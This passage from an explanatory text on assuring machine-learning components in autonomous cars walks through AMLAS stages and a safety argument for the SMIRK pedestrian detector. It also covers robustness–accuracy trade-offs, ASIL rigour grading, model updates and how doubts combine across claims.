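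Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. They often start from a pattern, an argument with blanks to fill in. Patterns save work, but reusing one where it does not fit can be dangerous. For example, an argument for a warehouse vehicle may assume the vehicle can safely stop for anything, which is false on a country road.

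### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a pattern for each stage of the method:

| Stage | What developers have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the environment described | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
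| Requirements | The requirements on the model capture what the system needs | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | A log of how the team collected and altered the data, and checks of the result |
| Learning | The team chose a suitable kind of model and trained it properly | A development log and internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets every requirement on data that its developers have not seen | Independent tests, formal proofs or both |
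| Deployment | The component stays safe inside the complete system and in use | Tests of whole scenarios, and a log of expected errors with a response to each |

The scoping stage of AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis assigned the right requirements to the component, an assumption that the safety case for the whole system has to prove. If SMIRK's engineers had overlooked ghost braking, the detector could have made the car dangerous even with a flawless AMLAS argument.

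In the verification stage, a separate team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail and does not share its data with the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers can always find a model that gets one particular image right without fixing the broader type of failure that the image is an example of.

AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. Borg and colleagues counted 34 pieces of evidence in it and found that even SMIRK's minimal operational design domain (ODD) led to a large safety case.

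### An argument for the pedestrian detector

The top claim of an illustrative argument could be that, within SMIRK's ODD, the detector contributes no more than a tolerable risk of hitting a pedestrian or braking without cause. The table shows four supporting claims based on the sample requirements from the hazard analysis. A complete argument would also need a claim about false detections.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
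|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The detector misses a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters | 14,978 separate encounters without a miss | The test encounters resemble those on the road |
| Robustness | The miss rate per frame stays at or below 10% in each listed condition | Separate results for low sun, partly hidden people and a scratched lens | The list includes every condition that matters |
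| Uncertainty | When the detector gives an object a pedestrian probability below 1%, the software can safely ignore it | Stated probabilities compared with labels, separately for each condition | The car is in a tested condition, or a run-time monitor notices that it is not |
| Interpretability | The detector relies on the person and not on the background | A search for planted shortcuts, and tests with edited backgrounds | Real shortcuts resemble the planted ones |

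AMLAS allows the interpretability claim only because it is linked to safety. A detector could pass every test by relying on a shortcut in the test images, so interpretability evidence that it does not rely on one makes the other results more credible.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the test encounters resemble those on the road. The evidence for all four claims comes from images that the team selected, so a poor selection would cast doubt on all four. SMIRK's final verification, for example, used three human figures, and its simulated scenes contain only what somebody scripted. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their non-pedestrian examples have very little variety. Images that a separate team collects on real roads would help, unlike more simulated images of the same figures.

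A detector can perform well overall but poorly on a subgroup. SMIRK's developers allow their detector to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7 per cent of images. In the final verification, it missed them in 0.18 per cent of images overall, but in 165 of the 1,031 images (16 per cent) where pedestrians were partly hidden. The team recorded this in its log of expected errors and concluded that the detector met all its requirements. An assessor who applied the 7 per cent limit to this subgroup would have to reject the robustness claim.

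### Conflicts between the properties

Evidence for one claim can weaken another. SMIRK's detector on its own produced 330 false detections in 158,066 images within 80 metres, a rate of 0.21 per cent, which is twice the permitted 0.1 per cent. The team therefore relied on the autoencoder, the monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects:

| Final verification | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
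|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 0.1% of images | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 metres | No separate limit | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% of images | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| Groups of five frames with at least two misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor discarded 2,762 correct detections along with 307 false ones. All the limits still held, so the argument was formally sound, but the losses were very uneven. The rejected pedestrian was the construction worker in 2,546 images (92 per cent), the child in 203 and the businesswoman in 13. The development images included no work clothes, which probably explains why the monitor treated the construction worker as unfamiliar. It could also reject a person in a poncho for the same reason. An average limit on missed pedestrians can therefore hold even when a safety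 measure shifts risk onto people who work on roads.

The losses did not show up in the tests of the whole system. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always began braking at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. These tests are reassuring about isolated misses, but 25 encounters are far too few to support a limit of one miss in 5,000.

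Abstaining can reduce availability much more than it did in SMIRK. In Patel and Jung's lidar tests, the strict thresholds that still worked after conditions changed discarded more than 70 per cent of the correct detections. A system that rejects so many outputs is hardly available, so its safety depends mostly on the fallback.

Training for robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed this in 2018 with small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 3.5 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Training on attacked photographs raised accuracy under attack to about 46 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3 per cent.

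Which network makes fewer errors depends on how common such attacks are. If a share q of images is attacked, the two are equally accurate when

95.2 · (1 − q) + 3.5 · q = 87.3 · (1 − q) + 46 · q

This gives a q of about 16 per cent. Below that, the ordinary network is right more often. Random sensor noise is usually much less harmful than a deliberate attack of the same size, so q for a car on an ordinary road is probably well below 16 per cent. A team that wants robustness to fog should train for fog instead of accepting a general loss of accuracy to protect against attacks.

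The conflict between simple models and performance can be milder. In 2019, Rudin's group used photographs of 200 bird species to test networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. Depending on the base network, their accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of their ordinary counterparts. A model simple enough for a person to work through by hand would probably lose far more accuracy on camera images.

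Hawkins and colleagues treat the choice between candidate models as a problem with several competing objectives. A sensible approach is to derive a minimum for each property from the hazards, discard every model that falls below any of them, and choose among the rest. The minimums should also apply to subgroups, or a team may not notice a trade-off like the one that affected the construction worker.

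### From test methods to an ASIL

Neither this kind of argument nor ISO/PAS 8800 establishes which integrity level the detector can support. Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) propose a way to establish this for ASIL A and B, the two lowest integrity levels for cars. Their scheme adds three phases to the ISO 26262 life cycle, for preparing data, training the ML model and deploying it. Each phase has desired properties, such as robustness, uncertainty handling and interpretability, and suitable methods for achieving them.

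CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) explains the link to integrity levels. Engineers test the output of each phase for its properties, and each test method has a rigour value that reflects how effectively it achieves the property. More effective methods lead to a higher ASIL. The table shows how the idea could work for SMIRK, with illustrative methods:

| Phase and output | Robustness | Uncertainty handling | Interpretability |
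|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare data: labelled images | Count the images for each combination of conditions and look for gaps | Have two people label the same images and measure how often they disagree | Check whether brightness or location alone predicts the label |
| Train model: fixed weights | Measure the miss rate in each condition | Compare stated probabilities with labels | Search for planted shortcuts |
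| Deploy model: detector running in the car | Repeat the tests with the production camera and computer | Test whether the monitor triggers a response in time | Check that recordings allow investigators to find a simulated fault |

The rigour values are inspired by IEC 61508, which distinguishes three grades. The lowest has few or no objective criteria for accepting a result. The middle grade has objective criteria that give high confidence that the property is present. The highest requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof.

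For robustness to fog, an engineer's judgment that the results on some foggy images are acceptable would be evidence of the lowest grade. A test with 3,000 encounters and a limit set in advance could reach the middle grade, and a proof covering a whole range of fog could reach the highest. Suppose a company accepts the lowest grade for ASIL A and requires the middle one for ASIL B. If eight of the nine cells in the table reach the middle grade and the ninth only the lowest, the detector should get ASIL A, because averaging the grades would hide the weak cell.

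Gracic and Pawelke work at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, which reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme. One developer says it helped them find and document gaps in the data for their model. Another says they can now evaluate performance separately for each scenario, which gives them objective criteria for release and reduces time-consuming tests in the vehicle. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for faults found or tests saved. The benefits are plausible, but they concern how the work is organised, not the number of accidents.

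### Whether rigour limits failures

A high rigour rating does not limit how often a detector fails. Two teams could apply the same methods equally well and still get very different miss rates, as could two carmakers that both follow ISO/PAS 8800.

Supporters of the scheme can reply that demanding a failure rate only from learned software would be a double standard, because ISO 26262 has always graded methods for programs instead of setting failure rates. In one of its tables on error handling, which Salay and colleagues reproduce, graceful degradation is the only highly recommended mechanism at ASIL C, and independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at ASIL D. The table gives no figure for how many failures either mechanism prevents.

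The reply is right about the standard, but it leaves out that a failed test means something different for a learned component. When a test exposes a fault in the radar logic, a programmer corrects it, so more rigorous testing leaves fewer faults. For the detector, more rigorous testing only measures the remaining error rate more precisely. It could establish beyond doubt, for example, that a detector misses one pedestrian in 50.

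The scheme can accommodate the objection, because methods at IEC 61508's middle grade of rigour need objective acceptance criteria. The ASIL shows only that a team worked carefully if the team chose its own criteria. When engineers derive the criteria from the hazard instead, the detector has to meet a tolerable miss rate, and the rigour rating indicates how much to trust the result.

The restriction to ASIL A and B also matters for SMIRK. ISO 26262 assigns one of these levels to a hazard with the highest severity and lowest controllability only if the situation is rare. Ghost braking has that severity and controllability, and driving on country roads is common, so the requirement not to brake without cause could be at ASIL C or D, outside the scheme. Engineers could reduce the severity by limiting how hard the car brakes on camera evidence alone, but the car would then protect real pedestrians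 less well.

### After a model update

After the poncho accident, SMIRK's developers would retrain the detector, and the old safety argument would no longer describe the software in the car. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and they may also have to return to earlier stages. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team that goes back to its data after a requirement fails in verification.

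How much of the argument survives depends on the change:

| Change | What can stay | What the team has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with images of ponchos | Hazard analysis, and limits on missed pedestrians | Test results, corrected probabilities, monitor thresholds and the search for shortcuts |
| A new camera | Hazard analysis, and limits on missed pedestrians | All of the above, plus much of the training and test data |
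| Extending the ODD to dusk | Tests of the formula in the radar logic | The hazard analysis and everything that depends on it |
| No change to the car, but many more people on e-scooters | Records of how the team trained the model | The evidence that the test data represent the road |

The last row is easy to overlook because nobody has touched the software. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft proposal for robots, treat such a change in the surroundings separately from a change in the system. If a robot's behaviour drifts from its certified state, the operator should restrict what it may do. If the surroundings drift, the certified state is no longer a valid reference, so somebody has to certify the robot again or revise its ODD. Eide and Holt define compliance as the distance between the current and certified states, but accept that no single number can measure it, so operators have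 to watch several indirect signs.

They also propose that every update start with a fresh baseline and that every confirmed failure that led to recertification become a compulsory test. SMIRK's tests would then always include a person in a poncho. This is a good rule, but the tests need new images each time, because the developers may have trained on the old ones.

Frequent updates create a statistical problem too. A detector that misses exactly one pedestrian in 5,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test with 14,978 encounters. If a company produces 20 such detectors over several years and tests each on fresh data, the probability that at least one passes is

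1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 per cent

An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the team tested, including those it rejected.

A model that keeps learning while in use would need a new argument after every change. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, developers would have to show that all possible changes in behaviour are safe, which is infeasible in most cases. SMIRK avoids the problem because its weights stay fixed between releases.

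### How far to trust the argument

An assessor must judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion that the system is safe. AMLAS marks points in the argument where developers must give further reasons for confidence, for example in how they managed the data. It also calls for more independent verification when the model is more critical. For a medical model, this can mean using test data from other hospitals and a verification team from another organisation.

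Doubts accumulate when a conclusion needs several claims. If d₁ to dₙ are the probabilities that the individual claims are false, then

confidence in all the claims ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

If an assessor has 5 per cent doubt about each of four claims, they can be sure of only 80 per cent confidence that all four are true.

As with a second monitor, further evidence for the same claim helps only if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If tests and formal proofs each leave a 10 per cent doubt about robustness, and these doubts are independent, together they leave 1 per cent. But if both methods use images from the same team, and there is a separate 5 per cent chance that these images do not represent the road, about 6 per cent doubt remains. A third method using the same images would hardly reduce it.

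These percentages are judgements, so an assessor should not treat the total as a measured probability. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. In this example, new images from other roads would remove more doubt than a better proof.

Assessors also need to know who is responsible for each claim. SMIRK's industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. They accept that this threatens the validity of their work. The compromise was reasonable for a simulator, but the assessor of a real car should insist on a named person who takes responsibility for each claim and can answer questions about it.
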